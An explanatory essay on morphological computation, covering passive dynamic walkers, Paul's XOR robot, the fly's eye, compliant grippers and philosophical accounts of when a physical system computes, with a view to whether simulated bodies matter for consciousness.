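# Morphological computation, simulated bodies and consciousness

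## What morphological computation is and why simulated bodies raise a problem

Morphological computation is a term from robotics for work that a body's shape and materials do in place of a brain or control program. For instance, a springy leg bends when it hits a bump, without a command. The idea has spread into the philosophy of mind, where people argue about whether a mind, particularly a conscious one, needs a body. Simulated bodies complicate its use there, because a computer can simulate a body and its surroundings by calculating their physics.

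### The passive dynamic walker

The usual first example of morphological computation is a machine with no brain. In *Passive Dynamic Walking* (1990), Tad McGeer, an engineer at Simon Fraser University in Canada, described a two-legged device that walks down a shallow ramp while "gravity and inertia alone generate the locomotion pattern". He took the idea from a toy that waddles downhill by itself, rocking sideways to lift each foot. His own machine was plainer, with stiff legs about half a metre long, a pin joint at the hip, and curved feet. To keep it from toppling sideways, he used a centre leg and a pair of outer legs that swung together. In a 1988 report, also titled *Passive Dynamic Walking*, he compared the gait to that of a person on crutches. He started the machine by hand at the top of the ramp, and after a few steps it settled into a steady walk. On a slope that drops 2.5 centimetres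 per metre, it moved at 0.46 metres per second.

Why does it walk, and why doesn't it fall over? McGeer's explanation begins with a wagon wheel that has lost its rim and rolls on the bare spokes. Each spoke hits the ground, carries the weight for a moment and passes it to the next, and each impact costs the wheel some speed. Let $\alpha$ be half the angle between neighbouring spokes, and let $r$ measure how far from the hub the wheel's mass lies, as a fraction of spoke length. The ratio of turning speed just after an impact to turning speed just before it is then

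$$\eta = \frac{\cos 2\alpha + r^2}{1 + r^2}.$$

On level ground the speed shrinks by this factor at every spoke until the wheel stops. On a slope gravity speeds it up again between impacts, and at one particular speed the gain equals the loss. A faster wheel loses more speed at each impact than it gains between impacts, and a slower one loses less than it gains, so either gradually returns to this speed without a sensor or program to correct it. McGeer showed that a small error in speed shrinks by a factor of $\eta^2$ per step. With $\alpha = 0.3$ radians, a typical human stride, and $r = 0.5$, the formula gives $\eta \approx 0.86$, so about three quarters of an error remains after one step and about a twentieth after ten.

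A walker has only two legs, so the free leg must swing forward in time to catch the next step, which it does as a pendulum. For an idealised walker with a heavy hip and large round feet, McGeer calculated that a step lasts about two thirds of the leg's full pendulum period, however long the step is. The timing of the gait therefore depends on gravity and how mass is spread along the leg. For the real machine, he calculated three patterns in which a small disturbance could develop from step to step, and all three die away. The slowest to die away is a sort of tottering, in which the error changes sign at each step and keeps 83 per cent of its size. He also calculated that a typical passive walker could withstand a shove about a quarter as strong as the one needed to topple a similar machine standing with its legs locked.

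Passive walking depends on precise details of the body. A little friction in the hip stops the machine from walking, so McGeer used ball bearings. Moving the legs' centres of mass by a few millimetres noticeably changed how the machine felt to the person starting it. The surroundings matter as much. The roboticists Pfeifer and Bongard (2006) remark in *How the Body Shapes the Way We Think* that a soft rug on the ramp is enough to stop a passive walker.

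McGeer's test machine had tiny motors that pulled up the swinging foot so that it would not scuff the ground. They did nothing to produce the gait, and they wasted about 3 joules per step, some fifteen times the energy that the walking itself dissipated. Knees solve the problem with less energy, since a knee bends by itself as the thigh swings forward. Hoffmann and Pfeifer (2012), in *The Implications of Embodiment for Behavior and Cognition*, and many others say that the walker has no motors, sensors or microprocessor, which is true of the toys and of later walkers but not of McGeer's test machine.

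Collins, Wisse and Ruina (2001) built a two-legged walker with knees and swinging arms that needed no motors. It was 85 centimetres tall, weighed 4.8 kilograms and walked at about half a metre per second down a slope of 3.1 degrees, using 1.3 watts of power, all from gravity. *An Uncontrolled Toy That Can Walk But Cannot Stand Still* (Coleman and Ruina, 1997) describes a toy that falls over in every standing position but walks stably. The simulations used to design it had not predicted this stability.

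McGeer's interest was practical. He compared his work to the gliders that the Wright brothers studied before they added an engine, and expected that a passive walker would need only a small source of power to become useful. Later machines supported this expectation fairly well. Hoffmann and Pfeifer describe two powered descendants, from Cornell and Delft, that walk on level ground. To compare their efficiency, they divide the mechanical work done by a machine's motors by the product of its weight and the distance it travels. The result is 0.055 for the Cornell robot and 0.08 for the Delft one, against estimates of 0.05 for a human being and 1.6 for Asimo, Honda's humanoid robot, which plans and enforces the path of every joint. However, Asimo could also climb stairs, which passive walkers cannot do.

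### Bodies, controllers and minds

The *controller* is the brain, circuit or program that receives sensor signals and sends commands to the body. It can be very simple. In the Delft robot, the sensors detect only contact with the ground, and the controller sends on-off signals to the motors once per step. *Passive dynamics* is the motion that a body makes without commands, under gravity, inertia, elasticity and contact. McGeer's walker moves almost entirely this way. Human walking also relies on it a good deal, because the leg swings forward largely as a pendulum. *Compliance* is how easily a material or joint gives way under force. Pfeifer and Bongard give the example of picking up a glass with a thimble on every finger. The thimbles stop the soft fingertips from moulding to the glass, so the brain has to place each finger much more carefully.

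*Embodiment* is harder to define. In a weak sense it means only that an intelligent system has a body. Pfeifer, Iida and Gómez (2006), in *Morphological computation for adaptive behavior and cognition*, regard that sense as trivial and focus on how a body's physics interacts with the information its controller handles. For example, when a person walks down a street, the scene moves across their eyes and pressure on their feet rises and falls. Walking produces both signals and synchronizes them, so the brain receives input that already has some order.

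*Consciousness* here means phenomenal consciousness. A system is conscious in this sense if there is something it is like to be that system, as there is something it is like to have a toothache. The word does not mean intelligence or skill. McGeer's walker is arguably skilled, but we have no reason to think it feels anything as it walks down the ramp.

*Functionalism* holds that mental states are defined by their causal roles, whatever material fills those roles. On this view, pain is roughly the state that injury produces and that in turn produces wincing, complaint and a wish for it to stop. Functionalism is closely related to *multiple realisability*, the thesis that different materials can support the same mental state, much as wooden pieces and a screen can show the same chess position. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave an extreme example when he remarked that we might be made of Swiss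 cheese and it would not matter. *Computing with bodies for Brain theory* (2013) shares the computational view of the mind but disputes this remark. It argues that being made of Swiss cheese would matter to the science of mind, because no good computational theory of mind can leave out the body and its environment.

Müller and Hoffmann point out in *What Is Morphological Computation?* that two devices can carry out exactly the same digital computation because its states are discrete, but a process that varies continuously can only be copied approximately. This limit applies to springs and swinging legs, whose motion is continuous.

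### Where the definition came from

Researchers built the machines before they had a theory of them. Between 2004 and 2006 the roboticist Chandana Paul examined how the form of a body changes the computation its controller has to do. Pfeifer, Iida and Gómez then described a "task distribution" among controller, body and environment, and illustrated it with robots from their laboratory in Zurich. They acknowledged that the idea had "defied serious quantification efforts". The best measure they could offer was a crude comparison, such as how much computation it takes to steer a leg forward and how much to let it swing. They even wrote that the movements that help an animal or robot to see are physical processes, not computational ones, and that the term "morphological computation" is apt because such movements affect what the nervous system must compute.

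In the same year, Pfeifer and Bongard published the definition that most later writers quote. They define morphological computation as the processes "performed by the body that otherwise would have to be performed by the brain". Their example is a runner's knee. When the foot strikes the ground, the elastic muscles and tendons let the knee make small adjustments that no nerve signal directs. They add that the passive walker needs no neural control to walk.

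"Brain" here has to mean any controller, since most robots have chips and no brain. The definition then in effect compares a body that does some job with a controller that would have had to do the job if the body had not. Leaving the job to the body is *offloading*. The definition identifies the body's contribution by what it spares the controller, and does not specify what kind of process goes on in the body instead. For example, a door closer spares people from having to remember to shut the door, but that doesn't mean the device remembers anything.

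Müller and Hoffmann find two incompatible ideas in the definition. A good body might reduce the total computation a task takes, or it might leave the total unchanged and move part of it from the brain to the legs. The body itself computes only on the second reading, and whether the walker's body does so is disputed. Füchslin, Dzyakanchuk and colleagues, in *Morphological computation and morphological control*, define the term more loosely as the use of a system's shape, materials and dynamics to make a computation more efficient. When this is applied to a control task, they call it morphological control, a name that fits powered versions of the walker rather well.

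Researchers from computer science, robotics, electronics, materials science, chemistry and biology met at conferences on morphological computation in Venice in 2007 and 2011. A 2013 workshop in Ascona, Switzerland, joined the subject in its title to soft robotics, the building of robots from materials that bend and stretch. Engineers had traditionally made robots stiff because floppy parts move in complicated ways that are hard to predict and control. Hauser, Ijspeert and colleagues, in *Towards a Theoretical Foundation for Morphological Computation with Compliant Bodies*, instead treated this complicated motion as a potential computational resource. Researchers were also trying to measure morphological computation by then. Zahedi and Ay (2013), in *Quantifying Morphological Computation*, set out to measure how much the body and the environment contribute to what an agent does.

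### What a simulator does with a body

A simulator stores the state of a system and repeatedly applies equations to advance it by a small step of time. For a rimless wheel, the state consists of the angle $\theta$ of the standing spoke, measured from a line perpendicular to the ramp, and the speed $\omega$ at which that angle changes. If the slope is $\gamma$ and the time step is $\Delta t$, in units that suit the length of the spokes, the program adds $\omega\,\Delta t$ to the angle and $\frac{\theta+\gamma}{1+r^2}\,\Delta t$ to the speed at each step. When the angle reaches $\alpha$, the next spoke has hit the ground, so the program resets the angle to $-\alpha$ and multiplies the speed by $\eta$. Simulating a walker with knees follows the same procedure but takes more calculation. Hsu Chen (2007) modelled one as a chain of three pendulums while the knee is free and two once it locks, and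 treated the knee's locking and the heel's landing as instantaneous collisions. The part of a simulator that calculates the next state from the present state and the forces at work is its *physics engine*.

With sensible numbers, the simulated wheel settles to a steady speed just as a real one does. But a processor has to carry out all the physics that happens without a processor when a real wheel rolls down a real slope. For example, the impact of a spoke on the ramp takes away 14 per cent of the real wheel's speed, and the simulator reproduces this loss by having the processor multiply a stored number by 0.86.

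The standard book on the subject is inconsistent about whether something like the simulated wheel has a body. Early on, Pfeifer and Bongard reserve the word "embodied" for real physical systems and call computer programs disembodied. Near the end, they describe Karl Sims's virtual creatures, which evolved and moved entirely inside a physics simulation, as embodied agents. This may be just a slip, but it is an easy one to make, because Sims's creatures had jointed limbs that stopped when they hit the ground.

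Whether a body's contribution is computation matters for theories of consciousness. If it is, a simulator seems able to supply it, since simulators compute, and a mind with a simulated body should lack nothing in that respect. If it isn't, a theory of consciousness that gives weight to the contribution needs some other reason for doing so.

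## How a body can spare its controller work

McGeer's walker has no controller, so it cannot show how much work a body can save a controller. That requires a machine in which the two share a job. The simplest example is a one-wheeled robot that Chandana Paul described in 2004, in which the wheel does part of a job that the controller cannot do alone.

### A robot that follows exclusive-or

The robot has two inputs, A and B, each either on or off. It moves only when exactly one of them is on, which is the logical function exclusive-or (XOR). The robot's controller consists of perceptrons, an early and very simple kind of artificial neural network. A perceptron multiplies each input by a fixed number, called a weight, adds up the results, and switches its output on if the sum exceeds a threshold.

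No single perceptron can compute XOR. To see why, let the weights be $w_A$ and $w_B$ and the threshold $\theta$, and count an input as 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off. The output must be off when both inputs are off, so $0 \le \theta$. It must be on when either input is on alone, so $w_A > \theta$ and $w_B > \theta$. Adding these two gives

$$w_A + w_B > 2\theta \ge \theta,$$

so the output is also on when both inputs are on, which is wrong for XOR. OR (at least one input on) and AND (both on) cause no such trouble. With both weights set to 1, a threshold of 0.5 gives OR and a threshold of 1.5 gives AND.

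Paul's robot has an OR perceptron, which drives a motor that turns the wheel, and an AND perceptron, which drives a motor that lifts the wheel off the ground.

| A | B | A OR B | A AND B | Wheel | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | off | off | still, on the ground | stays put |
| on | off | on | off | turning, on the ground | moves |
| off | on | on | off | turning, on the ground | moves |
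| on | on | on | on | turning, in the air | stays put |

Casacuberta, Ayala and Vallverdú explain in *Embodying cognition* that a neural network can compute XOR if it has an extra unit that switches on when both inputs are on and cancels their effect on the output. In Paul's robot, the AND perceptron detects when both inputs are on, and lifting the wheel cancels their effect.

Symons and Calvo show in *Computing with Bodies* that the body's contribution can also be written as a logical function. The body receives two signals, "turn" (from OR) and "lift" (from AND), and the robot moves if "turn" is on and "lift" is off. Only three of the four combinations occur, because AND is never on while OR is off. In the fourth, the wheel would hang still in the air and the robot would not move. A third perceptron could compute this function, with weights of 1 and −1 and a threshold of 0.5. An engineer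 could therefore choose between adding a perceptron and adding a lifting motor.

The two designs are not quite equivalent, because the output of Paul's robot is its movement, so anything that disturbs the movement changes the function. On a steep slope the robot might roll downhill with both inputs off, and its movements would then no longer follow XOR. A robot that used a third perceptron might also roll away, but the perceptron's output would still be correct. Symons and Calvo call the function of Paul's robot XOR*, because "the XOR function is impervious to hills".

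Symons and Calvo don't take the robot as evidence against multiple realisability, since many other bodies could combine the two signals in the same way. But they doubt that it has a clear boundary between controller and body. Its two perceptrons work together only through the wheel, so calling either or both of them "the controller" seems rather arbitrary.

Casacuberta and colleagues treated Paul's design as a thought experiment and built three Lego robots based on it. The first has a touch sensor and a sound sensor. When both are active, its motors push in opposite directions and it stays still. The third hides its touch sensors in bright light, so it follows XOR only when the light is low enough.

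### The fly's eye

The XOR robot is a toy example, since saving a perceptron wouldn't justify building one. The housefly's eye is a natural example of a body replacing a specific calculation.

To a fly in flight, nearby objects sweep past faster than distant ones, as they do for a passenger on a train, so the speed of the sweep is a clue to distance. But it also depends on direction. Suppose the fly travels in a straight line at speed $v$, and a stationary object lies at distance $D$, at an angle $\varphi$ from the line of flight. Only the part of the fly's velocity at right angles to its line of sight changes the object's direction, and that part is $v \sin\varphi$. The angle therefore changes at the rate

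$$\frac{d\varphi}{dt} = \frac{v}{D}\,\sin\varphi.$$

An object straight ahead doesn't sweep past at all, and one directly to the side sweeps past fastest.

The light-sensitive cells of the eye point in slightly different directions. If two neighbours point $\Delta\varphi$ apart, the image of the object passes from one to the other after a delay of

$$\Delta t = \frac{D\,\Delta\varphi}{v \sin\varphi}.$$

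Suppose first that the spacing is the same all over the eye, say 2 degrees, and that the fly moves at 1 metre per second past objects 1 metre away. The delay is then about 35 milliseconds for an object directly to the side and about 70 milliseconds for one at 30 degrees from the line of flight. A circuit that calculated distance from the delay alone would place the second object twice as far away as the first. To correct this, the brain would have to multiply each delay by the sine of the angle between the line of flight and the direction in which that pair of cells points.

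Now suppose that the spacing itself follows the sine, so that $\Delta\varphi = k \sin\varphi$ for some constant $k$. The two sines cancel, and

$$\Delta t = \frac{kD}{v}.$$

The delay now depends on distance and speed but not on direction, so identical circuits can serve every pair of cells. If $k$ is 2 degrees, the cells that point 30 degrees from the line of flight are 1 degree apart, and the delay is 35 milliseconds both there and at the side.

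The housefly's eye has this arrangement, with cells packed more finely towards the front than at the sides. In *From insect vision to robot vision*, Franceschini, Pichon and Blanes (1992) analysed it and designed a mobile robot that avoids obstacles on the same principle. The spacing cannot follow the sine all the way to the front, because it would have to shrink to zero there. The arrangement also helps only with forward motion. When the fly turns on the spot, everything sweeps past at the same rate whatever its distance, so the delays can't be used to judge distance.

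Evolution fixed the directions in which the cells of the fly's eye point, and this arrangement makes the correction without anything in the fly multiplying by a sine during flight. Müller and Hoffmann still describe the eye as taking over part of a transformation that the brain would otherwise have to perform later. This seems fair, because the transformation is well defined and one can say exactly which part the brain no longer has to do.

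### Grippers, assembly arms and crickets

The calculation that a body replaces is often harder to name. The coffee-balloon gripper is a bag of ground coffee that takes the place of a robot's fingers. The robot presses the bag onto an object, and the coffee flows around it. A pump then sucks out the air, which jams the grains together so that the bag holds its shape. Müller and Hoffmann report that the gripper holds objects by interlocking, friction and suction, and that it can pick up things as different as steel springs and raw eggs without sensory feedback. Its controller only has to place the bag and switch the pump on and off, whereas the controller of a hand with fingers would have to work out where each finger should go.

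Some factory arms that fit parts together have a rubber mounting, so the controller doesn't have to correct every small error. If a stiff arm pushes a peg towards a tight hole and misses slightly, the peg jams unless the controller detects and corrects the error. With a rubber mounting, the force of contact shifts and tilts the peg until it slides in.

A female cricket finds a mate by walking towards the male's song. Her ears are highly directional and respond mainly to frequencies between 4 and 5 kilohertz. In *Morphological Computation* (2018), the philosopher Marcin Miłkowski compares these ears with an ordinary microphone, which picks up everything from 20 hertz to 20 kilohertz. A robot cricket with such a microphone would have to do a lot of computation to filter out noise. Copying the cricket's ears removes most of this work.

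### Less computation, or the same amount elsewhere

All these bodies make their controllers simpler, but that doesn't show which of Müller and Hoffmann's two readings applies. The total amount of computation may have fallen, or it may be unchanged, with the body now performing part of it.

The second reading is common among roboticists. Akio Ishiguro (2014), in *Extracting the Full Power of Morphological Computation*, for example, infers from the way animals move that a certain amount of computation should pass from the control system to the mechanical system. The usual evidence is that the controller can be simpler, but this can't establish the second reading because we would expect it on either one. As Müller and Hoffmann say, even a measured drop in the controller's work doesn't imply that the body has taken over any computation. The second reading also assumes that a task requires a fixed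 total amount of computation, whoever or whatever does it. It's hard to see how that total would be determined, since different programs for the same task can differ enormously in how much they compute.

Geckos do not fit easily into either reading. A gecko can climb glass because weak attractions between molecules, called van der Waals forces, hold its feet to the surface. These forces need extremely close contact, which the gecko gets from structures that are flexible at every scale, from its bending limbs down to the hundreds of tips, each less than half a micrometre across, on every hair of its toes. Müller and Hoffmann observe that without such feet, a gecko would fall off the wall however large its brain was. The feet do not replace any computation, because no computation could hold the gecko to the wall.

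Hoffmann and Müller (2017), in *Simple or complex bodies?*, conclude that offloading computation is hard to defend as more than a metaphor. They find it difficult to imagine a real task that could be solved either "through the brain" or "through the body", with the two smoothly interchangeable. They are right about geckos and largely right about walkers, but the general claim seems too strong. In Paul's robot, a third perceptron can replace the lifting motor, at least on level ground. An eye with evenly spaced facets and a circuit that multiplies by the sine can replace the fly's eye. In both cases we can write down the function that the body supplies and have a controller compute it. We cannot do this for the gripper, because it never produces a set of finger positions in any form.

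### Miłkowski's case for avoidance

Miłkowski argues that bodies more often make computation unnecessary than take it over. His main example is the cricket. A robot with cricket-like ears does not have to filter its input, as one with an ordinary microphone does. He concludes that no filtering computation has moved anywhere, because it "is no longer required at all". He attributes the cricket's efficiency to the shape of its ears together with a lack of computation. He thinks "offloading" is at best a metaphor in such cases and prefers to speak of morphological control.

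The argument works well for the coffee gripper, since I doubt anyone could say where in the coffee the finger positions are calculated. It works less well for the cricket. The cricket's ear still filters sound, because it weakens sounds outside a narrow band before they reach the nervous system. A digital filter would weaken the same sounds by arithmetic. Miłkowski accepts that the ear is part of the cricket's computational machinery, and denies only that this role explains the saving. So people who agree about everything the ear does can still disagree about whether it avoids the computation or performs it, depending on what they count as computing.

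Miłkowski accepts that a body can compute. He treats Paul's robot as a genuine hybrid of electronic and mechanical computing, but objects that the mechanical part offers no advantage.

### Is the body a free resource?

Some enthusiasts suggest that an agent which moves computation into its body gets it for nothing. Miłkowski sets this out as an argument with two premises:

1. Morphological computation can direct some of the computational load away from the main processing unit.
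2. Load that moves outside the main processing unit provides a free computational resource.

Together, the two premises would imply that morphological computation provides a free computational resource. Miłkowski accepts the first premise but rejects the second. He grants that "free" is partly a figure of speech, since every physical process uses resources. He asks whether using the body makes computation especially efficient.

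Miłkowski argues that a purely electronic version of Paul's robot would almost certainly be more efficient, because lifting a wheel takes more time and energy than switching an electronic circuit. The mechanical version can also perform only one function and may fail in new surroundings, whereas a processor can run a different program. He extends the point to animals. Natural selection shaped neurons for computing and muscles for moving, so it would be surprising if muscles computed much faster than neurons.

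His more general objection comes from complexity theory, which studies how the number of steps in a computation grows as the input gets larger. New hardware normally changes the time per step, but not how the number of steps grows. Miłkowski mentions the IBM 7090, a computer with transistors that ran six times as fast as its predecessor, the 709, and used 70 per cent less power. Suppose a problem takes $2^n$ steps for an input of size $n$. In the same time, a machine six times as fast can handle inputs larger by only $\log_2 6$, which is less than 3. If a body is just another kind of hardware, it can't make a computationally hard problem easy either.

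Miłkowski considers the reply that animals mostly deal with small inputs and rarely meet the worst cases, which complexity theory usually measures. He grants that this is partly true but says that the body's contribution still takes resources. He also discusses physical systems of many interacting particles, which take a lot of computation to simulate, and doubts that robots can often exploit them for control.

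I think the best reply in defence of the body is that an animal already needs legs to walk and eyes to see, whatever they contribute to computation. Müller and Hoffmann similarly say that soft bodies are slow and noisy and have other tasks to perform at the same time, and yet "they are there for free, so to speak". Paul's robot is a poor test of this idea, because its lifting motor has no purpose beyond the computation. The fly's eye is a better test, because a fly needs cells that point in various directions anyway, and it isn't obvious that spacing them by the sine takes more resources than spacing them evenly. The argument from complexity theory has little force against this kind of claim, since reducing the computation by a constant factor may be all that a fly needs to avoid a wall.

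However, using the body to reduce computation involves trade-offs. An eye with its finest spacing towards the front sees less detail at the sides. Hoffmann and Müller add that a complicated body may solve part of a task by itself but can also be difficult to control, model, design and manufacture. Control engineers like bodies that respond in proportion to commands, so human-like bodies, which don't, are "a nightmare" for them. A soft body helps only if the way it moves suits the task.

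### Varying the body and the controller together

Researchers can study how much a body helps by changing it and seeing what happens to the controller. But a controller tuned to one body may work badly with another, which makes the second body look worse than it is. In *A Study of Morphological Computation by using Probabilistic Inference for Motor Planning*, Rückert and Neumann dealt with this by calculating a new controller for every body they tried.

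Their robot was a simulated pendulum of four links, a rough model of a person 2 metres tall who weighs 70 kilograms, with joints at the ankle, knee, hip and shoulder. In each trial it received a push at the shoulder and had to return to an upright posture. The joint angles and speeds at time $t$ form a list of eight numbers, $x_t$, and the controller turned them into four motor commands, $u_t$, by the rule

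$$u_t = O_t x_t + o_t.$$

The gains, a table of numbers $O_t$, determine how strongly each command responds to each angle and speed. Both $O_t$ and $o_t$ could change from moment to moment. A planning method chose them to keep down a combined measure of distance from the upright posture and motor effort. For comparison, Rückert and Neumann tried a simpler method that fitted constant gains to each body, and a constant controller that ignored differences between bodies.

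They first varied the friction in the joints. Without friction, the robot overshot the upright posture, and with a lot of it, the robot needed more energy to stabilise. The movement was smoothest in between, at a coefficient of about 12. In roughly the same range, the cost function was lowest and the controller's gains varied least over time. They took this variation as a measure of the controller's complexity. A suitable body thus made the best controller both simpler and more effective. With the constant controller that ignored the body, it was not clear which friction was best.

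Next they used a search program to change the lengths of the links by up to half. With a friction coefficient of 12, the search produced a thigh of 39 centimetres instead of 50, a trunk of 118 instead of 100, and arms half their original length. With the more elaborate controller, the cost after the search was 180 without friction, 167 with a coefficient of 9, and 220 with a coefficient of 30. With constant gains, the search produced different lengths, and the costs were 195, 184 and 241. The more elaborate controller therefore did better at each of these levels of friction when each controller had a body chosen to suit it. Finally, they added springs that pushed the joints back towards the upright posture, which reduced the cost drastically.

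Rückert and Neumann interpret their measure of complexity in terms of the second reading of offloading, but it doesn't show how the computation is divided between controller and body. They take widely varying gains to mean that the controller computes a lot and the body correspondingly little. Yet the rule for $u_t$ takes the same number of multiplications at each moment whether the gains vary or not. Steadier gains leave the controller less to store, but they hardly show that the springs have taken over the arithmetic. The planning method that found these simple controllers was also more complex than the methods it outperformed, so some of the computation had merely happened earlier.

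The cost function also favours the body, because it counts the effort of the motors but not the force of the springs. A motor could imitate a spring by pushing back in response to a joint's angle, or imitate friction by resisting in response to the joint's speed. But the cost function would count that effort, and the simulation would add random errors to the motor's force, as it did to every command. It added no such errors to the springs' force. This is a reasonable way to model real springs, which need no battery, but it means that part of their benefit comes from saving effort and avoiding error, which have nothing to do with computation.

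The study shows that a body and a controller have to suit each other, and that a well-chosen body can improve the best controller available for it. The robot was simulated, though, so one computer both simulated the body and ran the controller. The springs made the controller simpler, but the computer also had to calculate their forces at every half-millisecond time step.

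## When a physical process counts as computation

Unlike the springs in Rückert and Neumann's simulation, a real spring simply pulls. Whether it also computes something depends on what makes a physical process a computation. The mathematical definition that Alan Turing and others developed in the 1930s describes computation as an abstract procedure that transforms symbols by a finite list of rules. It doesn't specify what a physical object must do to carry out such a procedure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* illustrates the problem by comparing a calculator with a rock. The difference can't be that a computer can simulate the calculator, because a computer can simulate rocks and rivers too.

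### The rock that runs every program

One simple answer, called the simple mapping account, is that a system performs a computation if we can match its physical states to the states of the computation so that both go through them in the same order. Hilary Putnam proposed an early version in the 1960s, and in 1988 he argued that on such an account practically everything computes. Chalmers (1996) goes through the argument in detail in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*

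Putnam's argument concerns finite-state automata, which are abstract machines with a finite number of states and a rule for which state follows each one. His example is an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B.

1. Take any ordinary object, such as a rock, and watch it from 12:00 to 12:07.
2. The rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because changing radiation and gravity reach it from outside.
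3. Group together all the states that the rock passes through in the first minute and call the group $s_1$. Call the second minute's group $s_2$, and so on up to $s_7$. By step 2, no state belongs to more than one group.
4. Let the rock count as being in state $a$ whenever it is in $s_1$, $s_3$, $s_5$ or $s_7$, and in state $b$ whenever it is in $s_2$, $s_4$ or $s_6$.
5. Match $a$ with A and $b$ with B. The rock then goes through $abababa$ while the automaton goes through ABABABA, so the rock implements the automaton.

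The same method works for any object and any automaton that takes no input. For automata with inputs and outputs, Putnam concluded only that any object with the right inputs and outputs implements every automaton that has those inputs and outputs. John Searle argued less formally in 1992 that whether something computes depends on how an observer interprets it. On his view, the wall behind him could count as running the word processor WordStar.

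If these arguments work, a springy leg and the ground under it both perform every computation, so we would learn nothing about legs by calling the leg's contribution computation.

### What the rock would have done

Chalmers replies that whether a system implements a computation depends partly on what it would have done in other circumstances. If a system implements the automaton, then whenever it is in state $a$, however it got there, it must go on to state $b$. The rock fails this test, since a kick at 12:03 could have put it in a state that belongs to none of the groups. The automaton may also have states it never enters on a particular run, and Putnam's recipe matches no states of the rock to them.

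The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a simpler example, a rock that warms in the morning sun. If we match its successive temperatures with 0, 1, 0 and 1, it seems to be a logic gate that keeps reversing its own output. But the same rock at the same starting temperature would cool in the evening, so it fails a counterfactual condition like Chalmers's. It also fails a causal condition, which requires each state to bring about the next, because the sun causes the warming, not the rock's earlier temperature.

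These conditions exclude the rock, but Chalmers shows that they exclude little else. Any object with a clock and a dial still implements every automaton without input. A clock here is any part that reliably goes through a sequence of states, and a dial is any part that stays where someone sets it. With the dial at 1, we match the clock's successive states with the automaton's run from its starting state. With the dial at 2, we match them with a run from a state not yet used, and we continue with new dial settings until every state of the automaton has a physical counterpart. Each counterpart would lead to the right successor.

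Inputs make this harder, because what happens next then depends on which input arrives. But an object that records its inputs ends up in a different state after each possible sequence of inputs, and we can match each of these states with the state the automaton would have reached after the same sequence. Chalmers imagines a machine that laboriously tests whether a number is prime and then outputs zero either way. A device that always outputs zero would implement this machine if it had a dial and recorded its inputs.

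Chalmers accepts this odd result for automata whose states have no parts, and concludes that such automata are the wrong way to describe a mind. He proposes describing each state of a computation as a list of substates, $[S^1, S^2, \ldots, S^n]$, each of which must correspond to a separate region of the physical system. The regions must affect one another according to the computation's rules. A rock with a clock and a dial has nothing like this structure, and very few objects have the structure needed for a complex computation.

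*Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) retreats to the weaker claim that, over a limited time, every open system goes through the same sequence of states as a given automaton running a given program. Chalmers can accept this, since he thinks going through the sequence is not enough. He seems to be right about computation in the ordinary sense, because a film of a calculator at work shows the correct steps but can't do a different sum. It is less clear that he is right about consciousness, since it is hard to see how something a system never does could affect what it feels.

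### Using a physical system to find an answer

Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2014), in *When does a physical system compute?*, begin instead with how physicists use models. A physicist describes a physical system $p$ by an abstract model $m$, which might be a set of numbers. The system then changes into a later state, $p'$. Meanwhile, the physicist applies a theory's equations to $m$ and gets a prediction, $m'$. To test the theory, the physicist describes $p'$ in the same terms as $m$ and compares the result with $m'$.

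We can draw this as a square with the physical states along the bottom and the abstract states along the top. One route from $p$ to the final description goes up to the model and then across the top by calculation. The other goes across the bottom, as the physical system evolves, and then up. The diagram *commutes* if both routes give the same final description, or close enough for the purpose.

Someone who trusts the diagram needs only one of the routes. An astronomer predicts an eclipse by going across the top, without waiting for the Moon. A computer's user does the opposite and goes across the bottom to avoid doing the calculation. To add the binary numbers 01 and 10, the user encodes them as voltages, with a high voltage for 1 and a low one for 0. The circuit changes the voltages, and the user decodes the final ones as 11. Horsman and colleagues therefore define physical computing as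 "the use of a physical system to predict the outcome of an abstract evolution". They list four requirements:

- a theory of the device that people have tested and have confidence in;
- a way of representing abstract states by physical ones, for encoding the input and decoding the output;
- at least one physical operation that turns input states into output states;
- a fit between theory, representation and operation, so that the diagram commutes in the situations where people will use the device.

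Something must also do the encoding and decoding, and they call it the computational entity. It need not be human or conscious, and could be another computer. They insist that its presence is an objective matter, because we can observe, for example, whether a student is entering problems into a calculator and reading off the answers. Without such an entity, a device going through the same physical process is only potentially a computer. They compare it to an Egyptian inscription in the centuries when nobody could read hieroglyphs.

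On this account, a laptop that simulates McGeer's walker is computing because its user encodes a starting position and decodes a gait. Nobody uses the walker itself this way, so it is not computing, however well the simulation matches it.

Miłkowski criticises Müller and Hoffmann for adopting this account, because he thinks Putnam's argument defeats it. Miłkowski imagines an automaton that goes through six states as it accepts the word "robot". We can take any object, look at it at six ticks of an external clock, and declare that at each tick it represents the automaton's next state, even if the object never changes. The diagram appears to commute, so the object appears to have recognised the word.

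The objection doesn't seem to work. Horsman and colleagues explicitly reject computational descriptions that people can apply only after the event. They require a single general way of representing data, with no later adjustment, whereas Miłkowski's construction uses a separate one for each tick. Someone could announce all six representations in advance, but only if they already knew what the automaton would do, and then the object couldn't be used to predict anything. In 1996, Jack Copeland similarly objected to Putnam that whoever constructs the mapping does the work that the computer should be doing.

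Miłkowski also objects to requiring a user. His example is a homing missile that kills every living observer, and he finds it absurd that its guidance system would stop computing at that moment. This counts against requiring a living user, but Horsman and colleagues could reply that the missile's steering circuits decode what its processor produces. With that reply, more bodily processes could count as computation, since a brain might then be the user of an eye.

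### Mechanisms and representations

Miłkowski prefers the *mechanistic account*, which the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini also defends. Here, a mechanism is a set of organised parts that have functions, such as the digestive system. A computing mechanism has the function of processing states according to a rule. The rule depends only on differences between the states, not on what they are made of, a property called *medium independence*. In Miłkowski's example of an electronic thermostat, the signal that opens a boiler's valve could be a voltage or light in a fibre-optic cable, as long as the receiver responds to it properly.

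The mechanistic account allows for mistakes because it refers to functions. A broken calculator that gives 5 for 2 + 2 has failed to add, whereas on a purely causal account it has successfully computed some other mathematical function. Defenders of the mechanistic account disagree about where functions come from. Some say that parts get their functions from a process that selected them according to a design, and others say that parts get them by making a stable contribution to the goals of organisms. Either view rules out planets computing their own orbits. A third, looser view lets the theorist assign functions when explaining something. Miłkowski adds that a computational description must explain something that the plain physical description does not. Rocks rolling down a hill fail this test because physics already predicts their motion.

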